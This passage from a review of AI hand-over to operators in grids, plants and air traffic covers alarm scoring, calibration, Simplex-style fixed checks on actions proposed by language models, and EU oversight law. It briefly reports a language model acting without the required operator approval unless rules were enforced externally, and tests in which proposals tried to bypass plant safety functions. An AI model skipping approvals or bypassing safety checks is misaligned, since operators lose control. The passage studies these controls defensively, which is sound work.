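| Second | 47.6 | 54.7 | 31.2 |
| Third | 46.8 | 54.2 | 29.6 |
| Fifth | 27.9 | 42.2 | −5.5 |

The top two agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The scores imply that only one of these nine alarms named the area where the trouble was, while guessing among three areas would get about three right.

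The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over about 130 simulated days. Only about one in 16 was a valid warning of a failure. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped. Still, an operator who responded immediately to every alarm would usually have found that the agent could manage without help.

The winning entry combined fixed rules with a neural network. According to Marot and colleagues, the network quickly predicted how each action would affect the load on the lines. The agent used these predictions to search for sequences of up to four actions, then checked the best candidates in a full simulation. It sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload, and a rule prevented another alarm within three steps. The winning team published no paper, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar,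 Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) instead describes the network as recommending actions. It also describes rules that reconnected lines and restored the grid's normal layout when safe, and an emergency module that changed generators' output or disconnected lines if switching was not enough.

The winner thus raised an alarm when its search for a solution failed, without using an explicit confidence figure. The runner-up came closer to the hand-over rule. Alongside its fixed rules, it used a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be at each moment and allowed one when the estimate was above 70%. Adding this model raised the runner-up's alarm score by a few points in validation tests.

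### Later competitions and control-room tools

The 2023 edition used a grid of 118 substations and changed what agents had to predict. They now had to send an alert before the opponent disconnected a line, if they expected that they could not cope with its loss. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default payoffs for the following hour. If the grid fails, an agent that sent an alert gets 2 points and one that didn't loses 10. If the grid survives, an alert costs 1 point and silence earns 1. With a probability p of failure, the expected payoffs are:

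Alert: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Silence: −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p

The agent should alert the operator when p, its probability of not surviving, is above 1/7, or about 14%. At that threshold, it would send six false alerts for every true one.

Artelys, one of the contestants, reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its agent scored 61 for these alerts, against 49 and 47 for its closest rivals. Artelys also reports that it finished first, while van der Sar and colleagues place it second. Its agent ran the grid about as well as the others, so skill at running a grid appears to be partly separate from skill at predicting one's own failures.

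Tools built for real control rooms give the AI less authority. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an agent that was trained to act alone and then turned into an adviser. It produces a ranked list of actions in under three seconds, and the operator tests them in a simulation and confirms one. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, identify GridOptions, which the grid operator TenneT uses, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It presents evidence for and against several options, so that operators do more than accept or reject a single proposal.

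Viebahn (2025) evaluated the user experience of GridOptions, but the tool leaves every decision to the operator, so experience with it cannot show whether an AI would call the operator at the right moments. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* describes the help such tools give as one-way. Research on railways is at an earlier stage. In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching*, Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their evidence comes from a simulator and includes no user studies.

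### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

The hand-over rule does not catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence. Suppose that ten of the 800 daily decisions with 99.9% confidence arise in conditions unlike the training data, and that the AI gets half of them wrong. With the threshold at 90%, the AI's uncaught errors rise from 4.5 to about 9.5 a day. Raising the threshold to 99.5% would add 170 calls to the operator and catch none of the five new errors.

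Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern image classifiers tended to be overconfident, and that a simple rescaling of their outputs, fitted to held-out data, largely corrected this. But Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that even after such a correction, calibration deteriorated as test data moved further from the training data. It deteriorated least in ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. However, disagreement gives no warning when all the networks make the same mistake. In the 2021 competition, the two best agents failed in seven of the same weeks.

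Conformal prediction offers a more formal guarantee. It uses past cases to decide how long a list of possible answers must be to include the right one, for example, 95% of the time. The system acts if the list has one entry and calls the operator if it has several. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the list could miss a rare type of fault every time without violating it. It also holds only if new cases resemble the past ones, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar situations.

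CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports progress on the European project AI4REALNET up to September 2025, including work on conformal prediction and other estimates of uncertainty for grids, railways and air traffic. The project has defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, but the report includes no results from operators. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the project's uncertainty modules will be part of an open-source platform, which should make independent testing easier.

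A plant can also check for unfamiliar conditions separately. A fixed rule could call the operator whenever the squared prediction error from principal component monitoring passes its 1% limit, however confident the AI is. In the example, this rule would add about ten needless calls a day, and it would miss anything unfamiliar that doesn't show in the readings, such as a replay of old data.

The 2023 competition also tested agents on a more realistic simulator than the one they had trained on, which provides some evidence of how they perform in unfamiliar conditions. The Artelys agent's score fell modestly, from 66.2 to 61.7, and rose to 63.3 after retraining. This score excluded the alerts, so it doesn't show whether the agent's warnings remained reliable.

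Confidence also depends on what counts as a right decision. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had instructors from NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, assess two automated agents on exercises from the basic course for trainee controllers. One agent followed rules and the other searched for optimal routes. The assessors noted that both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart, but they graded safety as unsatisfactory in all three assessments, including a retest of the improved rule-based agent. Controllers have to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and the agents often didn't.

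Neither agent estimated its confidence or called for help. But an AI calibrated to predict whether aircraft would come too close could have reported high confidence in decisions that the instructors marked as failures. Calibrating it to expert judgement instead would take many judgements, because experts differ. When at least seven instructors scored each of 19 exercises, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement.

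### Calls that come too late

The winner of the 2021 competition missed three warnings, each time sending the alarm only ten minutes before the collapse. Late alarms often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. No confidence threshold could have helped an agent that assessed only the current state of the grid.

Looking ahead is the obvious remedy, and Marot and colleagues tested a simple version of it. Their first alarm rule sounded when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. Their second also simulated the loss of each vulnerable line in advance and sounded if that would cause a serious overload. They paired each rule with two agents on 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in failure:

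| Agent | Valid alarms, first rule | Valid alarms, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Searches for corrective actions | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Looking ahead helped both agents, but it helped the more capable one less. That agent solves the easy problems itself, so its remaining failures have more complicated causes. The rule also raised unnecessary alarms about overloads that the agent was about to fix. Warnings may therefore get harder to produce as the AI improves.

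Even when a system calls the operator with some time left to act, the handover can fail if the operator cannot make sense of the situation. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed, which was a reasonable response. The crew then had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments. They put the aircraft into a stall, never recognised it, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

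*Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* (Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understand why a system has called them. In an online experiment, 160 participants, 28 of them working train drivers, supervised simulated trains from a remote control desk. Eight times, a signal prompted them to take over. They then had five seconds of video to find the reason, which might be on the track, among the train's readings or in a notification. On average they found 5.3 of the eight reasons, and the drivers did no better than the others.

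A signal that also directed attention to the critical place more than doubled the odds of finding the reason (odds ratio 2.18), enough to raise a 58% chance to 75%. This is good evidence for calls that name the problem, although it comes from short videos and participants who were new to the display. The benefit also depends on the system pointing to the right place, and the grid agents usually named the wrong area. A confident pointer to the wrong place could be worse than a plain alarm.

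Some hazards develop too quickly for any call to the operator to come early enough. The competition's ideal of 35 minutes is well above the five or ten minutes that Bridges treats as the minimum for an operator's response, but in Spain the loss of synchronism came only 79 seconds after the voltage began to rise. The hand-over rule therefore needs another branch, in which the system acts first and informs the operator afterwards if the time left is shorter than the operator's tested response time. Acting first is much harder for a grid or an aircraft in flight, which have no equivalent of closing a tank's inlet valve.

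### Operators who are rarely called

When an AI handles the routine cases, operators lose the practice that prepares them for the hard ones. The winning agent in 2021 failed about once every 16 or 17 days. If five operators shared the shifts equally, each would face a real failure about every twelve weeks. An agent fit for a real grid would have to fail far less often. If it failed once a year, each operator would face a failure every five years. By Bridges' formula, even an operator who practises a response once a year fails about 13% of the time.

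One remedy is to send the operator some routine cases too. If the AI in the earlier example passed on 20 of its 99.9% cases a day, an operator who fails one time in ten would add about two errors, raising the total by more than a quarter. The AI could prevent most of these errors by working out its own answer and asking the operator about any difference before the action goes ahead. Some air traffic researchers propose permanently assigning the simple flights to automation and the rest to the controller. Controllers would keep their skills, but an aircraft under human control could then come into conflict with one under automatic control. So far the case for this division is mainly theoretical.

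Another proposal is to give waiting operators a second task to keep them alert. Schackmann and colleagues tested this with a demanding visual search task. Participants' accuracy on questions about the overall situation rose by about five percentage points, but their odds of finding the reason for a call fell by a third.

Simulated failures have better support, since the engineering students who saw their diagnostic aid fail in training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Drills for this design should include cases where the AI calls late, points to the wrong place or doesn't call at all. An attention budget could help schedule them. In the competition, an agent's unused attention was lost once the budget reached its maximum, but a control room could use it for a drill.

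## Fixed rules as a check on actions proposed by AI

An AI that calls the operator only when it is unsure still acts alone when it is confident but wrong. Separate software can stop some of these errors by using fixed rules to accept or reject each action the AI proposes. The plant's trips keep working whatever the software decides. People can read the rules even if the AI is opaque.

### The Simplex architecture

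The use of fixed rules to check an AI's proposed actions descends from the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed for process control in the late 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). In Simplex, a complex controller, which need not be proven safe, runs the process. A simple, trusted controller can keep the process safe, though perhaps less efficiently. A decision module switches to the trusted controller when the complex one's commands could lead to danger. It can switch back once the process is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

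The module has to switch to the trusted controller early enough for that controller to work. Suppose the tank would rupture at 12 bar, the pressure is rising by 2 bar a minute, and the trusted controller needs 15 seconds to close the inlet. The pressure rises another 0.5 bar in that time, so the module must switch by 11.5 bar.

In the original design, engineers verify the trusted controller and the decision module in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace the advance proof for the trusted controller. In one of their case studies, this approach prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the guarantee also holds only while the protective software is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*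 (2017) points out that if an operating-system fault crashes the trusted controller or the decision module, the plant is left unprotected.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the basis for protecting systems with learned components. Simplex needs a trusted controller, which is hard to find for a chemical plant because keeping a whole plant running after a pump fails is more complex than closing a tank's inlet. Recent designs therefore tend to reject a bad proposal and ask the AI for another.

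### A simulated plant run by language models

Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London tested this arrangement in *OperAItor*. Their simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of main and standby pumps, and 11 safety functions, six of which stop the plant.

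A language model takes the operator's place. It can change a control loop's set point or the production rate, start a standby pump, or operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. It cannot bypass a trip or change its settings, and the safety functions override its commands. The safety functions also read the true state of the simulated plant, so a faulty sensor that misleads the AI does not affect them. Real trips do not have this advantage.

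Ten of the 20 scenarios have a single fault, and the other ten have two or three. The faults include failed pumps, a stuck heater, a leak and a loss of cooling. Any fault that would have stopped the unattended plant lasted at least ten minutes beyond that point, so the AI had to do more than briefly delay the stop. A stop usually meant that a safety function had worked, so the experiment mostly measures how well AI avoids shutdowns rather than how well it prevents accidents.

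### The fixed checks, in order

The fixed checks come from Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, a framework for judging actions that language models propose for industrial plants. A proposal that fails one check is out, however well it does on the others. Suppose the pump that returns liquid to the top of the distillation column fails, and the AI proposes starting the standby pump. The software asks:

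1. Is the record complete? The AI must submit a valid record of its commands, evidence and reasons.
2. Does the evidence exist? The record must cite readings, alarms or pump states that the software has logged. The AI's own diagnosis does not count.
3. Does the record name the relevant hazard? Here, the column could run out of liquid.
4. Does the AI have the authority, and has it followed the procedure? This check also covers the plant's operating mode, the AI's stated confidence and whether the action is reversible. For example, the AI may not change set points after the plant has tripped.
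5. What would happen over the next 30 minutes? This optional check simulates the plant with and without the proposed action.

The simulation check uses a safety margin, which is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the protective limit:

margin = (limit − reading) / (limit − normal value)

The check rejects an action that would cross a protective limit, or that would reduce the lowest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. Suppose a tank has a normal pressure of 6 bar and a trip at 10 bar, and the pressure would peak at 8 bar if nobody acted, leaving a margin of 0.5. An action that raised the peak to 8.7 bar would pass, because it would reduce the margin by 0.175, to 0.325. An action that raised the peak to 9 bar would fail, because it would reduce the margin by 0.25, to 0.25.

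Vyas and Mercangöz compared five arrangements: checking only whether the plant could carry out the command, applying the first four fixed checks, applying all five fixed checks, using only a simulation, and using a second language model as a judge. The AI could submit up to four proposals for each decision. If the fixed checks or the judge rejected them all, the software sent no new command.

The simulation-only arrangement was more flexible. It looked for an action that would restore normal operation, but if it found none, it could choose the action that improved most on doing nothing. It could therefore allow an action that delayed a trip from 10 minutes to 25, even though the fifth fixed check would reject it for crossing a limit. In a real plant, the extra 15 minutes might give an operator time to fix the fault.

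The judge was a second call to the same language model. It read the proposal, the diagnosis and the plant's readings, then assessed whether the action addressed the fault, went in the right direction and was proportionate, without running a simulation. Because both calls used the same model, an error in the proposal could easily recur in the review. Misra and colleagues use software rather than a language model as the main judge, and it gives the same verdict each time on the same record with the same settings.

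### How much the checks added

Without an AI, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. *OperAItor* reports these results for its four language models (the numbers in the names of the last three give their size in billions of parameters):

| Model | Unchecked | Judge | Simulation only | First four fixed checks | All five fixed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
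| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The first three models each had seven stops without validation and averaged 6.8 across their 12 configurations with it, with a range of five to eight that is highlighted in the paper's abstract. Nearly all the improvement over the unattended plant therefore came from the AI's actions rather than from checking them.

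The checks could do little to help these models. Most configurations failed in the same seven scenarios, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leak from the drum that collects the condensed liquid. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they tried could keep the plant within its limits in the four cooling scenarios. A combination of actions might have worked. Otherwise, the right response was to call for help or shut down, which earns no credit when performance is measured by counting plant stops.

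Llama, the smallest model, gained much more from the fixed checks, and its stops fell from 13 to 7. The judge made its results worse. But the fixed checks may have helped mainly by prompting the model to act. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing without checks, but with the first four checks it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Those scenarios probably account for four of the six stops avoided. Rejecting bad actions can't explain that improvement, because the unchecked model proposed none. The likelier causes are the structured record, the feedback on rejected proposals or a difference in how the AI planned its actions, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

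The fixed checks and the simulation also seemed to help when the AI acted more often. In another set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped nine times with no checks, 11 times with the judge, and five times with either the first four fixed checks or the simulation alone. When the only fault was a leaking drum, the unchecked AI lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes if nobody had acted. The simulation-only arrangement instead cut production and reduced the flow from the drum back to the column, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

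Each configuration faced each scenario only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. For Llama to go from 13 stops to 7, at least six scenarios had to change outcome. If the checks had no effect, six changes would all go the same way about 3% of the time. For GPT-5 nano's fall from 9 stops to 5, the figure is 12.5%. Both calculations favour the checks as much as possible because they assume that no scenario got worse. They also treat the scenarios as independent tests, which the similar pump failures hardly are.

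### What the plant experiment leaves open

The simulation that checked each action was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current faults. Real operators never have such a copy. The process was also hypothetical, with altered reaction chemistry.

The simulated clock also stopped while the AI and the checks ran. With Mistral and the simulation-only check, a decision took an average of 405 seconds on the researchers' hardware. When the pump returning liquid to the column fails, the unattended plant stops after about 414 seconds, so an average decision would have left about nine seconds to act. GPT-5 nano with the first four checks needed 28 seconds, so some configurations could have been fast enough.

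All four models were small, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026. A stronger model might need less checking, but it might also find unwise actions that still satisfy the rules. GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first in 18 of the 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. But in a smaller test on difficult cases, both models kept proposing to send more liquid from the drum to the column while the drum was draining.

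No human operator took part, so the 18 stops occurred with nobody running the plant. A trained operator might have done better or worse than the AI. Even a fixed rule that started the standby pump whenever the main one failed would probably have been enough for the four single pump failures.

The fixed checks need testing too. Vyas and Mercangöz tested them on 20 cases with proposals designed to be inadmissible, and the checks blocked 12. Of the blocked proposals, four involved attempts to bypass a safety function, six lacked the required evidence and two skipped steps in a procedure. The paper presents this as an illustration, not an estimate of reliability, but plant operators would still need to know why the other eight were not blocked.

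### Checks on grid actions

Power-grid researchers have built similar systems. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes software that simulates each proposed action on a small test grid and blocks it if it would overload a line, cut off part of the grid or break another limit. A random generator stood in for a language model under attack and made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. The software let none of them through, while a filter that looked for suspicious wording in the instructions let through 210. The study also measured what happens when the grid model used for the check is wrong.

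The perfect score mainly shows that the software followed its own rules, because the same grid model defined which actions were unsafe. Rafy then introduced errors into what the software assumed about the grid:

| Size of error | Unsafe actions accepted when loads are wrong by up to this much | Unsafe actions accepted when every line's true capacity is lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
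| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in line capacity do more damage than random errors in the loads because they all go in the same direction, while the load errors partly cancel out. If the model gives a line a capacity of 100 megawatts but the true figure is 80, an action that puts 90 megawatts on the line will pass the check. Lowering every limit in the model by 20% would prevent this, but would also block safe actions wherever the original figures were right.

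The software also leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it could have approved an action that worsened the voltage rise behind the Iberian blackout, provided the action broke none of its limits.

Some grid agents add a rollback, which reverses a failed action. In Zhang, Saber and colleagues' *Grid-Agent* (2025), a language model plans a correction and the software applies it to a copy of the grid. A validator then checks whether the plan solved the problem without creating new ones. If not, the software restores the copy and the language model tries again. Four of the six language models they tested solved every scenario. The two smallest solved 63% and 44%, which shows that a model may still fail to find a working plan even when rollback undoes its bad ones.

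This kind of rollback is safe because it happens in a simulation. On a real grid, an operator can reconnect a line that should have stayed connected, but cannot undo the trips its loss has already caused. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents GridDebugAgent, which changes a simulated network and then calculates whether any violations remain. On a live grid, that calculation would need to come before the change.

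Rules about permission are easier to enforce than rules about physical consequences. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a layer of fixed rules between a language model and a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. The model could use only listed tools and a limited number of steps, and some actions needed an operator's approval. Each approval covered one action with its exact settings, worked once and expired after five minutes by default. Every figure in the results shown to the operator had to come from the underlying data or calculations, not from the language model.

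The rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models, including runs where a user falsely claimed authority. Without the layer that enforced the rules, one of the models went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it. This is strong evidence for enforcing permissions outside the model instead of asking the model to respect them. However, the actions that needed approval were a simulation and two forecasts, none of which would change a real grid. About 6% of tasks also failed in 590 runs with the main model, even though the rules held in every run.

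Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that evidence for the safety of grid agents still comes mostly from tests, not formal proof. They recommend keeping the privileges to advise, supervise and act separate. An AI allowed to run forecasts would then not automatically be allowed to open a breaker.

### What fixed checks cannot catch

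A fixed check can confirm that a reading is in the log, but not that the reading is accurate. Given the false valve signal from Milford Haven, the fixed checks could have approved sending more liquid into the full vessel. A simulation starting from that signal would have reproduced the error.

Like an alarm review, the checks cover only hazards that people have thought of. Engineers record the plant's hazards and procedures in a plant profile for the software. Misra and colleagues warn that gaps or errors in this profile can produce misleading verdicts.

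The simulation check can pass a series of actions whose combined effect is unacceptable, because it compares each action with doing nothing from the plant's current state. If four actions in a row each reduced the margin by 0.2, all four could pass and leave a margin of 0.2. The pressure in the tank would then be 9.2 bar, above the alarm at 8 bar. A limit on the total change since the fault began would prevent this.

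Harm can also come after the simulated period ends. In one of *OperAItor*'s scenarios, a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, and the unchecked AI repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure target. This upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the plant stopped nearly four hours after the fault began. The first of those changes might have looked harmless in a 30-minute simulation.

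Rejecting every proposal is not always safe either. Misra and colleagues count holding, verifying and calling for help as valid actions, so the AI does not have to invent a correction, but the process keeps moving in the meantime. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a deadline, after which a safety fallback takes control if no plan has passed. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar fallback after a fixed number of attempts. A deadline is safer when time is short, because a slow model could still be on its second attempt when the process reaches its limit.

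## Accountability, official guidance and law

Fixed checks can reject many of an AI's bad proposals, but they don't settle whether a person should have to approve the rest. Security agencies and lawmakers mostly want people to stay in control. The case for this has four separate premises, of which three are empirical and could be false at a particular plant, and the fourth concerns responsibility.

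### Four premises

| Premise | Kind of claim | What it supports, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Operators know context that the model lacks | Empirical | Asking the operator when that context could change the decision |
| Operators catch the model's errors | Empirical | Approval or a veto, if there is time |
| Practice keeps operators able to take over | Empirical | Regular manual control or drills |
| Someone must answer for the outcome | Responsibility | Giving real power over the system to whoever has to answer for it |

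CISA and its partner agencies use versions of all four in their 2025 guidance. They also argue that involving operators builds trust in the AI, but this benefit is doubtful because operators who trust a system more may check it less.

Operators often know things that the model does not. For example, an operator may know that a maintenance crew has just opened a bypass valve that no sensor covers. A company can give the model more of this information by connecting it to work permits, but some of what operators know is never written down.

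The second premise needs more than examples of people catching errors, because people also reject good advice. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals a year and 20 are wrong. An operator catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 2% of the right ones:

Without the operator: 20 errors

With the operator: 10 + (980 × 0.02) ≈ 30 errors

If a wrong action and a wrong rejection do equal harm, the operator's review makes the outcome worse. The review helps only if the operator rejects fewer than about 1% of the correct proposals, or if a wrong action does at least twice as much harm as a wrong rejection.

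The third premise is a stronger argument for practice than for requiring human approval. An operator who mostly approves the AI's actions gets little experience of running the plant by hand. Drills would give operators more of that experience, and a company could hold them even if the AI acted without approval.

The fourth premise is about who ought to be responsible for an accident, so no experiment can establish it. But it does not require a person to approve each action. Nobody approves a pressure trip when it closes the tank's inlet, yet the company is still responsible for the trip's setting and maintenance. The premise also depends on the factual question of whether the person held responsible could have changed the outcome. An operator who has ten seconds to act and no independent reading to check usually cannot change it.

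### The 2025 joint guidance

The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because an AI may respond too slowly for some processes. In its announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) shortened this to a recommendation to include a human in the loop for critical decisions. That leaves each company to decide which decisions are critical. The guidance is mainly about learned systems, so it is hard to read as a call for people to approve ordinary automatic trips.

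The agencies' firmest advice is that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial plants, partly because these models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also urge caution with any AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If an AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety limits, other sensors or changes in the plant's state as points where a person steps in.

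Companies should also define thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems. The agencies give no figures, but for an AI that adjusts the tank's inlet flow, a plant might return to the ordinary control loop if:

- the AI sends no valid command for ten seconds;
- its pressure forecasts over the past hour have been wrong by more than 0.3 bar on average;
- the pressure passes 7.5 bar.

The first two conditions measure the AI's performance, and the third measures safety. Like an alarm, the rule needs hysteresis, or control could switch back and forth every few seconds. The fallback can be conventional automation or manual control, but manual control only works as a fallback if operators have practised it recently.

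The agencies recommend that operators ask for a clear account of how the AI reached its output. But they note that explanation tools are designed to help developers, and leave open whether these tools are adequate for industrial control. Their advice on training is easier to act on. Staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and know what to do if the AI is wrong.

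Several recommendations would make it easier to determine who was responsible for an accident. Companies should agree in advance what the supplier, the installer and the plant are each responsible for. Contracts should require suppliers to report signs that their AI can give improper advice, and should let the operator disable AI features under stated conditions. Logs should record the AI's decisions under its own identity, because if its commands appeared under the operator's login, investigators could blame the operator for actions the operator never took.

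All of this is voluntary. The agencies also acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly written for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

### Which systems count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, as the German network regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm briefing McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an infrastructure system has to meet three conditions under the European Commission's draft guidelines:

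- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- It helps to run road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or to supply electricity, gas, heating or water.
- The organisation that uses it has the official status of a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same software can therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. Chemical plants and fuel depots are not on the list, so an AI that protects the tank of flammable liquid would not be high-risk as critical infrastructure. It might still be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products, such as pressure equipment.

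The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May. They are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show where the draft draws the line:

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
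|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Software that warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | No | The existing safety systems work independently |
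| Forecasts of grid imbalances | No | There is no direct link to harm |

The second and third systems are hard to tell apart, because both detect anomalies and leave the decision to a person. The Commission argues that the outage warning is low-risk partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. But a missed warning can do harm if operators have come to rely on the system, even if its supplier describes it as an extra precaution. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took a silent alarm screen to mean that the grid was healthy.

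*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this test narrower because it excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. But the second part of the definition could still cover a warning system that operators depend on. The draft guidelines came out before the amendment became law, so the final version may treat such cases differently.

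### What an overseer must be able to do

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rules on human oversight. Suppliers must provide the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives information or recommendations;
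3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action. An AI could close a valve by itself and still comply, provided that people could oversee it effectively. Only certain biometric identification systems need two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

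The article sets no minimum time for a person to respond. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which gives regulators grounds to object to a stop button that nobody could press in time. But it gives designers no guidance for cases where harm occurs within seconds, as it did in the Iberian blackout.

A stop button for an AI also needs a tested fallback, like the one that CISA and its partners recommend, because stopping the AI does not by itself make the process safe. If an operator switches off an AI that is controlling the voltage on a grid, for example, something else has to control the voltage.

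The second ability on the list, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest safeguard because operators who know about the bias may still accept a wrong diagnosis if they have no other reading to compare it with. Article 26 of the Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

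### The delay to December 2027

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers gave two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would apply the rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's account, the Commission had wanted to link the start date to a decision that the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, so the duties are due to start even if the standards are late again.

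Many systems will stay exempt after that. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. If a private grid company installed such a system in 2030, the supplier would not have to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Learned detectors need retraining as equipment ages, so their exemption will largely depend on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant design change.

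### The US profile and the nuclear regulator

In April 2026, NIST began work on guidance for AI in critical infrastructure. It will be a "profile" that applies the general advice in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to this field. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note, sets out the plan. The profile is meant to cover needs such as predictable behaviour, explainability, thorough testing and safe failure, and to help infrastructure companies state their requirements to suppliers.

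The note gives eight examples of AI systems with features that would make them more trustworthy. Only one, a tool for monitoring compliance and risk, explicitly keeps a human in the loop. Another alerts human supervisors when its performance degrades. Most of the others rely on technical safeguards, such as a fail-safe controller for a robot, or a check that a plant-monitoring system is still operating in the conditions it was verified for. The profile may therefore put less weight on human approval than the joint guidance does, though a list of examples is weak evidence of what the final text will recommend.

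On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites companies, regulators and researchers to join a group that will comment on the work. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile.

Nuclear power shows how a sector regulator can link scrutiny to autonomy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023), described four levels of AI use:

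| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Insight | Gives guidance that does not affect the plant's safety or control |
| 2. Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, which a person vets and carries out |
| 3. Operation | Makes decisions and acts under human oversight |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Operates without relying on human intervention |

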